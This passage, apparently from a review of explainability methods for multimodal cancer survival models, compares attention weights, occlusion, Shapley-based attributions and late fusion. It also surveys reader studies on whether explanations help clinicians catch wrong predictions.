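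Software often handles such differences poorly. *Digital Registrar* describes a system that extracts facts from reports with 92.0% accuracy at its own institution but 77.5% on TCGA reports. Part of the gap came from facts missing from the TCGA reports, and accuracy was 88.0% when those fields were excluded. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) found that a classifier's false alarm rate varied between laboratories in Kentucky, possibly because of wording, though differences in the cancers they diagnose could also explain it. *PathLang* (2026) calls sensitivity to language a major unresolved problem in models that link pathology images with text. PS3's text encoder is a model of this kind, trained on image captions from sources such as medical Twitter.

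Two further shortcuts, report length and the pathologist's expectations, are harder to remove. The reports that the language model in *SCRIPT* classified as high-risk had a median of 220 words, compared with 134 for the low-risk ones, although the two groups overlapped a lot. Loeffler and colleagues warn that a pathologist who knows that a tumour is deeply invasive, or has already come back, may describe it in more aggressive terms.

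None of these studies measured how much a cancer survival model relies on hospital wording. Models that use slide images carry a similar risk, since *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that slide encoders also capture features of the institution. Whether testing would reveal this reliance depends partly on how researchers divide the patients. Raza and colleagues took hospitals into account when they formed their test groups. Song and colleagues balanced theirs by demographics, deaths and cancer type but don't mention hospitals, so reports from one hospital could appear in both training and testing, which would make a model that relies on hospital wording seem better at predicting survival than it is.

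### A sentence that states the stage

Suppose a model gives a colon cancer patient a high risk score, with 60% of the attention weight on the pathology report. The most highlighted segment is "Adenocarcinoma, pT3 N2a, five of 18 lymph nodes positive". The tumour has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall and spread to nearby lymph nodes, so the highlight makes medical sense.

The oncologist learns that:

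- the sentence survived scanning and selection, so the model had access to the stage;
- this segment received more weight than any other in the attention step behind the chart;
- the sentence is worth checking against the original document, because an error in it could affect the score.

The oncologist still doesn't know:

- whether the sentence raised the score, by how much, and compared with what;
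- whether the model responded to "N2a", to the word "adenocarcinoma" or to the way this hospital writes its staging line;
- whether the model also got the stage from another sentence or a clinical variable, in which case deleting this one might change little;
- whether the score adds anything to the stage, which the oncologist already knew.

The model's developers could answer some of these questions by editing the report. They could change "N2a" to "N0" and "five of 18" to "none of 18", make any other mention of the nodes match, and run the model again. A clear fall in the score would show that the model uses the node findings in this patient's report. They could also restore the original facts and rewrite the sentence in another hospital's style. The score should then stay the same, and if it changes, the model is responding to the wording.

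## Do other attribution methods explain these predictions better?

Editing a patient's report and rerunning the model measures how the risk score responds to a change in the input. Several general methods do something similar for whole modalities. They explain one patient's prediction better than attention weights do, because they measure an effect on the output. But their results depend on choices such as what replaces the missing data. None of the main studies compared its method with modality attention weights in the same cancer survival model, so how much better these methods are is unknown.

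### Masking the input piece by piece

The occlusion method in *What are you looking at?* hides one small piece of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. The pieces are words of a report, entries in a table or blocks of an image. For patient $k$, let $p_0^k$ be the normal output and $p_{i,l}^k$ the output with piece $l$ of modality $i$ masked. The contribution $m_i$ of a modality over $N$ patients is

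$$d_i = \frac1N\sum_k\sum_l \left|p_0^k-p_{i,l}^k\right|, \qquad m_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

The contributions sum to 1, so a chart of them looks just like a chart of modality weights.

The researchers trained one model on chest X-rays and their written reports to recognise 14 findings. For one patient, the model correctly found "support devices", a category that includes catheters. The text contributed 0.76 and the image 0.24. On average across the 14 outputs, the words "no" and "acute" had the largest effect and "catheter" had the smallest, but "catheter" had the largest effect on the "support devices" output. The 0.76 and 0.24 therefore describe how text and image affected all 14 outputs, most of which were unrelated to this patient's diagnosis. A survival model that outputs a single risk score would avoid this problem.

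Taking absolute values hides whether a modality raised or lowered the risk score. When the remaining modalities shared the deleted one's weight, deleting the kidney patient's image raised her risk score by 0.52, deleting her report raised it by 0.44, and deleting her gene data lowered it by 0.56. As absolute shares, these changes become 34%, 29% and 37%, which don't show that the image and the report had been lowering her risk.

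The result also depends on how much is masked at a time. Suppose one phrase in a report raises the risk by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.4. Masking them separately and adding the sizes of the changes gives 0.9, but masking the whole report gives 0.1. If two sentences both state the tumour grade, masking either one alone changes nothing, so masking them separately underestimates the effect of the grade.

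Occlusion is most convincing when it shows that a model ignores a modality. The researchers also predicted relapse in 444 patients with head and neck cancer from CT-based tumour outlines and clinical data. In one of their models, the contribution measured by occlusion was 0.00 for the image and 1.00 for the clinical data. Its C-index was 0.605, compared with 0.678 for the same type of image network alone, so the combined model had lost useful information. The researchers noticed that modalities with larger contributions tended to predict better on their own. They don't treat this as formal validation, and a model can rely heavily on a modality that predicts poorly.

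### Separating shared from specific information

*Disentangled and Interpretable Multimodal Attention Fusion for Cancer Survival Prediction* (Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIMAF, a model designed to separate what slides and genes have in common from what only one of them contains. Like PS3, it condenses the slide into 16 prototypes and the genes into 50 pathways. In two of its attention layers, each modality attends only to itself, which produces a slide-specific and a gene-specific vector. In the other two, each attends to the other modality, which produces two "shared" vectors. A linear layer turns the four vectors into the risk score.

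Separate layers don't guarantee separate information, so training adds a penalty to the survival loss:

$$L = L_{\text{survival}} + 7\,\big[\,DC(z_{\text{gene}}, z_{\text{slide}}) + DC(z_{\text{specific}}, z_{\text{shared}})\,\big].$$

$DC$ is the distance correlation. It is high if patients who are far apart in one set of vectors also tend to be far apart in the other, and 0 if the two sets are independent. After training, the researchers score the four vectors with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability* describes a successor, DIMAFx, which replaces the model's plain averages with learned weighted ones and adds a detailed analysis of breast cancer.

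| Model | C-index | Distance correlation | Share of attribution on shared vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMAF without the penalty | 0.711 | 0.779 | 47% |
| DIMAF | 0.715 | 0.524 | 75% |
| DIMAFx without the penalty | 0.700 | 0.766 | 43% |
| DIMAFx | 0.708 | 0.471 | 75% |

These figures are averages over breast, bladder, lung and kidney cancer in TCGA. The separation does not reduce accuracy, but it is incomplete. In kidney cancer, the distance correlation between the specific and shared vectors was still 0.93 in DIMAF and 0.79 in DIMAFx.

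Eijpe and colleagues conclude that much of the predictive information is shared, and that without the penalty the model wrongly stores it in the specific vectors. But the penalty itself may have produced this result, because moving predictive information out of the specific vectors is one way to make them less dependent on the shared ones. Two versions of DIMAF with almost the same accuracy put 47% and 75% of the attribution on shared vectors, so neither figure establishes how much of the predictive information about cancer survival is shared.

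The word "shared" is also too strong. When a slide prototype attends to the genes, the attention step returns a weighted mix of gene vectors, and the slide only sets the weights. Nothing in the formula restricts that mix to information also visible on the slide, so a signal found only in the genes could pass through this layer and be counted as shared.

The breast cancer analysis gives more informative explanations than a bar chart. Solid tumour tissue had similar Shapley values in two patients, but one patient's predicted risk was much higher. Her tumour was oestrogen-receptor-negative and had low activity in the late oestrogen response genes. However, the researchers used attention weights to choose which pathways to examine, so they could have missed a pathway with little attention and a large effect. They also could not work out what biological information was in the most important shared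 feature, which was based on a KRAS signalling pathway.

The breast cancer predictions themselves may be weak. About 94% of these patients were censored. When the researchers adjusted the C-index for censoring, DIMAFx's score fell from 0.760 to 0.553, below the 0.611 of a model that used only age and sex. If the predictions are weak, even a perfectly faithful explanation of them would be of little use.

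### Which modality mattered if most of the signal is shared?

In DIMAF, the slide-specific vector received 8% of the attribution on average, the gene-specific vector 18% and the two shared vectors 74%. (These figures differ slightly from the table because of how the paper groups the vectors.) The slide's total share ranges from 8%, if the genes get all the credit for the shared part, to 82%, if the slide does, and the model's calculations don't determine which division is right.

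In the earlier example, where the slide and report both showed a high tumour grade, the slide alone would have been enough to produce the score, but removing it while keeping the report would not have changed the score. The slide's Shapley value of 0.25 averages these two effects and matches neither. An oncologist would learn more from seeing the predictions made with no data, the slide alone, the report alone and both than from any percentage. The oncologist would also see that the two sources agree, which may be the most useful thing to know about overlapping data.

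### Attributions that change over follow-up time

A risk score reduces a whole survival curve to one number. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the predicted survival probability at chosen times. Its method, SurvSHAP-IQ, computes an effect for each input and an interaction for each pair of inputs at each of these times, so each patient gets a set of curves.

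Interactions appear on the survival probability scale even if the model contains none. Suppose a Cox model doubles the hazard because of the slide and doubles it again because of the genes. Each doubling squares the survival probability. At a time when survival would otherwise be 90%, either modality alone lowers it to 81%, a loss of 9 percentage points, and both together lower it to about 66%. The joint loss of 24 points is 6 more than the sum of the separate losses. At a later time, when survival would otherwise be 50%, either modality alone lowers it to 25% and both together lower it to about 6%. The joint loss is now 6 points less than the sum, so the interaction has changed sign. The slide's Shapley value has also grown from 12 to 22 points, although the slide doubles the hazard throughout.

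Langbein and colleagues therefore note that only the log-hazard scale, on which a Cox model adds its effects, shows the original structure without such artefacts. In one of their own examples, a model of survival with eye cancer, a small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative, which the researchers say suggests redundancy. The negative interaction might come from the survival scale alone, because two factors that each halve the hazard, with no redundancy, have an interaction of −7 percentage points when survival would otherwise be 50%.

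In simulations with known effects, the method recovered those effects on the log-hazard scale under the conditions where the researchers' theory predicts it should. Its attributions also added up almost exactly to the fitted models' predictions. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is right, but attributions that add up can still be misleading.

The number of combinations doubles with every added input, and Langbein and colleagues consider exact calculation feasible up to about ten inputs. Their breast cancer model used eight clinical variables and slides averaging 523 patches. To explain it, they kept only the six patches with the most attention, which left 14 inputs and 16,384 possible combinations. In the patient they show, these patches received high attributions, and all the interactions were within a modality rather than between the slide and the clinical data.

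Selecting patches by attention brings back the problem that Shapley values were supposed to solve. In the earlier three-patch example, the patch with the least attention added the most risk, so this selection could have excluded it from the analysis. High attributions for the selected patches don't show that the selection was good either, because the researchers had no low-attention patches to compare them with. They could have added some random patches as a control, or treated groups of similar patches as the inputs so that every part of the slide was represented. No selection is necessary when the inputs are only three whole modalities.

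### Stating the uncertainty of a contribution

A contribution of +0.40 is uncertain because it comes from a model trained on a limited number of patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each modality's contribution. They use half of the data to train a separate model for every combination of modalities. For each person in the other half, they calculate how much each modality improved the prediction. They estimate how the upper and lower percentiles of these values depend on a person's characteristics. For a new patient, the 5th and 95th percentiles would form a 90% interval.

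The method scores a set of modalities $S$ by how much it reduces the prediction error:

$$v(S) = \ell(y,\hat\mu_\varnothing) - \ell(y,\hat\mu_S(x_S)),$$

where $y$ is the true outcome, $\hat\mu_\varnothing$ a prediction without any data, $\hat\mu_S$ the model trained on $S$, and $\ell$ the error. This answers a different question from the oncologist's. Suppose the slide raises a patient's predicted chance of dying within a year from 0.4 to 0.7. If she dies, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and the slide's contribution is +0.27. If she lives, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.49, and the contribution is −0.33. The slide raised her predicted risk by the same amount in both cases. A negative value here means that the slide made the prediction worse, not that it lowered the risk.

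Chandy and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the intervals contain the true contribution, but a correction for the smoothing in their estimates can push that bound below the nominal 90%. They tested the method on 557 people in an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for memory and thinking from three types of brain scan. The experiments mainly show that one or two well-chosen modalities can predict about as well as all of them.

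Using the method for cancer survival would require an error measure that works for censored patients, whose true outcome is unknown. The intervals also describe a family of separately trained models rather than the one that produced the patient's score. A simpler first step is to retrain the hospital's model several times and report the smallest and largest contribution for the patient. This range would have no coverage guarantee, but it would show whether "the slide raised your risk" still holds when the model is retrained.

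### Credit for data nobody collected

Many patients have no gene sequencing, and some have no usable report. The model may still need something in that place, and an attribution method may give the substitute credit. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, a study from October 2026, calls this phantom attribution. If $\varphi_k$ is the Shapley value of modality $k$ and $M$ the set of missing modalities, it is the share

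$$\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\varphi_k|}{\sum_k|\varphi_k|}.$$

The study predicted which of 307 people with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. All 307 had complete data. The study hid every combination of four costly modalities: MRI, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. It then restored the real data to see what would have changed.

All five ways of handling missing modalities produced phantom attribution. Measured against a sample of real participants, its share was 12% when the model received average values and a flag marking them as missing, 13% when the model skipped the missing modality or used a learned placeholder, 18% with average values alone, and 23% with values estimated from the person's other data. With all four modalities missing, the share ranged from 28% to 45%. Accuracy hardly differed between the five methods, so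 a developer who compared only accuracy would not have noticed the phantom attribution.

Some of this credit may be accurate. If a model can detect that a scan is missing, it can learn that patients without the scan differ from others, and its prediction then depends on the absence. The study could not separate this effect from credit for invented values. In either case, a clinician who reads "PET scan: 15%" will assume that the patient had the scan.

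Suppose nobody had sequenced the kidney patient's tumour and the software had filled in the average gene profile, which has a projected value of 5. With the same weights, the genes would contribute 0.45, or 59% of the total absolute contribution, and the attention chart would still show 9% for the genes. Measured against the average patient, the genes would contribute zero. This better describes what the hospital knows about her genes, but it doesn't show how much the real result could change her risk score. The developers could find out by running the model with the gene profiles of many similar patients. If their projected values ranged from 2 to 8, her risk score would range from 0.00 to 0.54.

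The dementia study's restoration step shows why such a range is useful. Adding the real PET scan changed the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points in 26–43% of cases, depending on how the model had handled the missing scan. Adding the real genetic test result caused a change that large in only 3–10% of cases.

The study also had four language models turn the attributions into 51,200 short reports for doctors. When the prompt did not indicate that data were missing, the three open models mentioned a missing modality only 48% of the time. Naming the missing modalities in the prompt raised this to 88%. But their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct only 27–41% of the time, because the attributions don't contain that information. When software checked each statement by running the prediction model with the real data, accuracy rose to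 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For a real patient, the missing result isn't available for this check, so the report would have to use plausible values or leave the statement out.

### Models that add up separate risk scores

Instead of explaining a complicated fusion step afterwards, developers can choose one that is easy to explain. With late fusion, the final score can simply be a weighted sum of the modalities' separate risk scores:

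$$r = \beta_S\,r_{\text{slide}} + \beta_R\,r_{\text{report}} + \beta_G\,r_{\text{genes}}.$$

Each term is the signed contribution of one modality. In the five-input model by Song and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in the report's score adds 0.78 to the log hazard, compared with 0.72 for the slide and 0.67 for gene expression. If a patient scores one standard deviation above average on the report, half a standard deviation below on the slide, one and a half above on gene expression, and average on everything else, the contributions are +0.78, −0.36 and +1.01. Her oncologist could see from the signs that the slide lowers her predicted hazard while the other two inputs raise it. The contributions add up to 1.43, which corresponds to about 4.2 times the hazard of a patient with average scores.

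This explanation is exact for the fusion step but not for the steps before it. The slide's score may itself come from an attention model, which brings all the problems of attention heatmaps. Overlap between inputs also affects the coefficients, which is why cancer type has a negative coefficient in the same model.

Late fusion also makes missing data easier to handle. *Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* describes it as the approach most robust to missing modalities. A missing score can be set to zero, the average value, so that it contributes nothing. Fitting a separate set of coefficients for each combination of available modalities would be better, and three modalities need only seven sets. The slide should count for more when there is no report containing the same facts.

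Late fusion may be less accurate, because Raza and colleagues argue that it misses interactions between modalities. *Attention-Based Multimodal Survival Prediction with Cross-Modal Bilinear Fusion* (2026) reports that multiplying features from pairs of modalities predicted recurrence substantially better than joining the feature vectors. But joining vectors is different from adding up separately trained risk scores, and it can produce a large model. In the glioma study by Swift and colleagues, the network that joined the vectors had 8.8 million adjustable parameters for 575 patients, while the more accurate bilinear network had 0.54 million. The larger network could have done worse because it overfit. All four models in that study behaved almost additively, which suggests that an additive model would be nearly as accurate on those data.

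The simulations by Langbein and colleagues show how the accuracy lost by using an additive model depends on the disease. When the true effects were linear and additive, an additive Cox model had a C-index of 0.759, slightly better than the 0.742 of a flexible model. When the simulated data included an interaction, the Cox model reached 0.725 and the flexible one 0.780. Late fusion would lose less accuracy than the Cox model in some settings, because each modality's model can be as complex as necessary and only the interactions between modalities are left out.

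Developers can measure any accuracy lost by using an additive model if they train it and a cross-attention model on the same patients. *When Slides Met Scans* (2026), a kidney cancer study, is designed to compare cross-attention with alternatives that include averaging the standardised risks from separately trained models. If the additive model predicts about as well, there is little reason to use cross-attention and then try to explain its predictions.

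### The methods compared

Attention and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that did well in the slide-removal tests, are included for comparison.

| Method | Sign | Evidence of faithfulness | Computing cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | None | Poor in slide-removal tests; hardly tested for whole modalities | None beyond the prediction | A weight can differ greatly from the effect |
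| Relevance propagation | Raises or lowers risk | Beat attention in slide-removal tests | One backward pass | Untested on fused survival models |
| Occlusion | None | Measures real output changes; no formal validation | One run per masked piece | Misses repeated information; depends on mask size |
| DIMAF and DIMAFx with Deep SHAP | Raises or lowers risk | Plausible biology; no removal test reported | Special training, then low | The shared part depends on the training penalty |
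| Shapley interactions over time | Raises or lowers survival at each time | Recovered known effects in simulations | Doubles with each input if exact | Attention may preselect the inputs |
| Conformal Shapley intervals | Improves or worsens accuracy | Proven coverage bound, for retrained models | One model per combination of modalities | Doesn't explain the patient's risk score |
| Late fusion of risk scores | Raises or lowers risk | Exact for the fusion step | Almost none | Misses interactions; overlap distorts coefficients |

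## What can a clinician safely conclude from such an explanation?

A clinician can conclude from a chart of attention weights how the model weighted its inputs at one step of the calculation, and very little else. A faithful attribution supports the stronger conclusion that a particular input raised or lowered the patient's risk score by a certain amount, compared with a stated reference. Neither shows whether the score is right or what to do about it. Experiments suggest that explanations often make people more willing to follow a prediction without making them better at spotting a wrong one.

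### Five questions about one patient

The kidney patient's oncologist would probably want answers to five questions.

| Question | Attention weight | Faithful attribution | What else the oncologist needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is her risk high? | No answer | Explains the score, not the disease | Medical knowledge of her tumour |
| Can I trust this prediction? | No answer | Can give a reason for distrust | Accuracy in patients like her |
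| Did the model use a flawed input? | A hint at most | Often, if someone recognises the flaw | The original data, and a rerun after correction |
| Would another test help? | No answer | No answer | Reruns with the results the test might give |
| Should her treatment change? | No answer | No answer | Evidence on what the treatment does |

A clinician can't conclude from an explanation alone that a survival prediction is accurate. A model can use a tumour's grade just as a pathologist would and still be wrong about how long patients with that grade live. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, many Swedish breast radiologists said that a detailed, image-based explanation of a risk score would help them decide whether to trust it, but an oncologist also needs to know how the model performed in similar patients, including whether its probabilities matched their outcomes.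 The C-index doesn't measure that match, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Explanations are more useful for finding a flawed input. If a heatmap is bright over a fold in the tissue, someone should look at the slide and perhaps scan it again. However, the model may still have used the fold even if the heatmap is dark there.

Whether another test would help depends on the decision as well as the model. Suppose the oncologist would offer extra treatment to anyone with a five-year risk of death above 30%, and the patient's predicted risk without gene data is 45%. If the plausible gene results would put her between 35% and 60%, the test could change her score a lot without changing what he offers. If the threshold were 40%, the same test might be worth doing, because the result could put her below it. The 9% bar for gene expression doesn't show whether the test could move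 her across either threshold.

### Why a faithful explanation is not a cause of the outcome

If changing "N2a" to "N0" in the colon cancer patient's report lowers the risk score, the words affect the score, but the cancer in her lymph nodes is unchanged. An attribution is a causal claim about the software, so it doesn't show which factors in her body or care affect her survival.

An input can predict survival without influencing it, as the blue ink did in the earlier example. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the gene SPP1 raised the glioblastoma patient's predicted risk, but that doesn't show that blocking SPP1 would have prolonged the patient's life. The gene might only be more active in tumours that are dangerous for some other reason.

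Past treatment makes the problem worse, because a survival model learns how long patients lived with the care they received. Suppose oncologists have always treated an aggressive tumour type with an effective drug, so that these patients live as long as everyone else. The model learns that the tumour type doesn't raise the risk, and a faithful attribution gives it a value near zero. The value is near zero because the drug works, so an oncologist who concluded from it that such a patient could skip the drug would be making a dangerous mistake.

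A high risk score doesn't show that more treatment would help. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a quarter would lower one patient's risk from 40% to 30%, but another patient with a 40% risk might have a tumour that resists the drug and gain nothing. A prognostic model can give both patients the same score based on the same features. Telling them apart requires comparing treated and untreated patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

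### Did heatmaps help doctors notice a biased model?

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions either alone or with a heatmap. Each clinician reviewed short case histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

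Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 |
| Standard prediction with heatmap | +4.4 |
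| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with heatmap | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost eleven points with the biased models, and heatmaps recovered only about two of them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but clinicians who had them still did much worse than with no AI.

This test was fairly favourable to explanations, because the heatmaps did reveal the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that they don't indicate pneumonia and discount the prediction. Attention heatmaps on tissue slides would probably help less, since they often don't show what the model relied on.

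### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Many studies show doctors a prediction and an explanation together and compare their judgements with those made without AI. Any improvement could then come entirely from the prediction. Researchers can separate the two effects by recording the doctor's own judgement first, then showing the prediction, and only then adding the explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (May 2026), includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of it changed for the worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted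 Decision-Making* (2026), predictions also improved accuracy and explanations added no further improvement, but participants' confidence rose only after they saw the explanations.

The review covers 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, though some of these compared the explained system with no AI. Only six tested directly whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

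There is little evidence on attention itself. Ud Din and colleagues counted 101 uses of explanation methods, and two of them were attention maps. Most studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. In the review's real-time hospital study, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

The two studies that found a safety benefit both had doctors compare alternatives. One showed them similar past cases, and the other presented arguments for and against a diagnosis. A survival model could similarly show oncologists the outcomes of several patients with comparable tumours. This would at least give them information about patients, which a heatmap does not.

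*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists who saw explanations that pointed to features of the individual case were more accurate than those who saw typical examples of a diagnosis. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a prediction without an explanation.

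### Recent reader studies in cancer

The study closest to multimodal cancer models is *BC-SMART* (Tang, Weng and colleagues, 2026). Its model combines MRI scans, biopsy slides and clinical variables to predict whether chemotherapy given before breast cancer surgery will produce a complete response, meaning that the pathologist finds no remaining invasive cancer. It does not predict survival. The study used data from 705 women at four institutions, and the model reached an AUC of 0.901 on the external test group.

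BC-SMART uses late fusion, in which a logistic regression combines the scores from each modality. It also displays heatmaps and Shapley values. Junior and senior teams of specialists both performed better and felt more confident with it, but the abstract gives no comparison with a version that showed only the prediction, so the gains can't be attributed to the explanations. If the results followed the same pattern as those of the neurosurgery study, most of the gains would have come from the prediction.

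Clinicians also cannot use BC-SMART alone to choose between chemotherapy and another treatment. All the women received chemotherapy, so the model can estimate who will respond to it but not how any of them would have done with a different treatment.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) separated the AI's recommendation from its explanation. Ten radiologists staged lung cancers on PET/CT scans, then saw the recommendation, and finally the explanation. Each read three cases, each with a different type of explanation: a heatmap, a plot of features and a decision tree. All three types made the radiologists say they were more likely to adopt the system, but only one radiologist revised a stage after seeing an explanation.

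The study used no AI model. The researchers took the recommendations and explanations from a consultant radiologist's reports and presented them as mock AI output. The explanations were plausible by design, and there was no model for them to be faithful to. The radiologists' enthusiasm is therefore good evidence of what doctors like, but it provides no evidence about whether a real system's explanations are accurate. The study's test of usefulness was also very easy to pass, because it compared ratings on a five-point scale with the lowest possible score.

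*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis, then its probabilities, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. But every clinician saw the stages in the same order, so fatigue could also have contributed.

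In the same experiment, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when the AI's stated confidence was 90% or higher than when it showed no confidence score. The paper suggests the cause was over-reliance on a model that was right only about 80% of the time. The statistics deserve caution because a much larger drop of 8.7 points with low-confidence predictions was far from significant, which may indicate an error in the table.

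### When the explanation agrees with the doctor

A doctor who already suspects an aggressive tumour may take a bright heatmap over that tumour as confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied how agreement with an AI affects pathology experts. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image.

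The researchers focused on cases where the experts were wrong. When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's original estimate, and both were wrong in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's had 0.25. When the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's and 0.47 for the expert's. The experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with them, rating their confidence at 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it disagreed.

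Some of this difference may come from how the researchers selected the cases. The agreement group included only final answers that were wrong in the same direction as the AI, which tends to leave out cases where the expert corrected the error. Separate weights are also hard to estimate for two numbers that are close together. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret, and worrying, because these experts were more confident in wrong answers.

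The AI in this study gave a number without an explanation, but explanations can have a similar effect. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The clinicians used an AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, and did not change those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its explanations overlapped with their own (correlation 0.087).

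Doctors also follow predictions they would have rejected on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable.

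### What happens when people see each modality's verdict?

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to showing people a modality chart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they asked 240 people whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. An AI gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications. Half the participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications.

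The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Agreement therefore gave no reason to trust the verdict more.

| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

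Participants who saw that the sources agreed followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree made almost no difference. Written explanations improved overall accuracy a little, again mainly because participants followed the AI more. Even the group that saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, and would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice.

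The participants were ordinary car buyers making a yes-or-no choice, and an oncologist with a risk score may behave differently. The display also showed verdicts, not attention weights. But the result is a warning about late-fusion models that show a separate risk for each modality. If the slide and report both indicate high risk, an oncologist may count them as two independent opinions, although both describe the same tumour. Developers who show separate risks should state on the screen that they describe the same tumour.

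It may help if clinicians make their own decision before seeing the AI's result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision, then counting how often right decisions became wrong as well as how often wrong ones were corrected. In survival prediction, a hospital would have to wait for patient outcomes to count these, but it could measure much sooner how often oncologists change their decisions after seeing the software's prediction.

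### Should hospitals rely on validation or explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known case for validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises their view as being that common explanation methods may not achieve their aims for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. On this view, the oncologist should ask how the model performed on patients from other hospitals before asking why it gave this patient a high score.

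Others on this side argue that explanations can do harm. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Babic and colleagues' argument that explanations added after the fact produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One argument for relying on validation is that doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol and metformin without fully understanding how they work, because tests show that they do. Critics reply that AI transfers to new settings less reliably than a drug. They cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not use many of the images taken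 in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures concern the model's training data and development, which a hospital can examine without an explanation of each prediction. The Thai example supports them, because a trial run at the hospital would have revealed the lighting problem, which a heatmap would not have fixed.

The argument that explanations help catch errors is stronger for individual patients. A model that usually works in validation may still fail for a particular patient, such as one with blue ink on her slide. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* says that attention on tissue folds, debris or scanner artefacts may reveal that a model has learned a spurious pattern, but that attention maps don't fully represent how the model reached its decision. Another argument in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that accuracy alone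 doesn't guarantee better health, because the benefit also depends on how doctors respond to the output.

Another argument is that patients are owed an explanation, because a patient can hardly consent to a treatment without some understanding of why her doctor recommends it. People disagree about whether she needs to understand how the software works or the likely benefits and harms of the treatment. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A modality chart seems a good example, since being told that the image had 66.5% of the attention would not help the kidney patient decide whether to accept more treatment.

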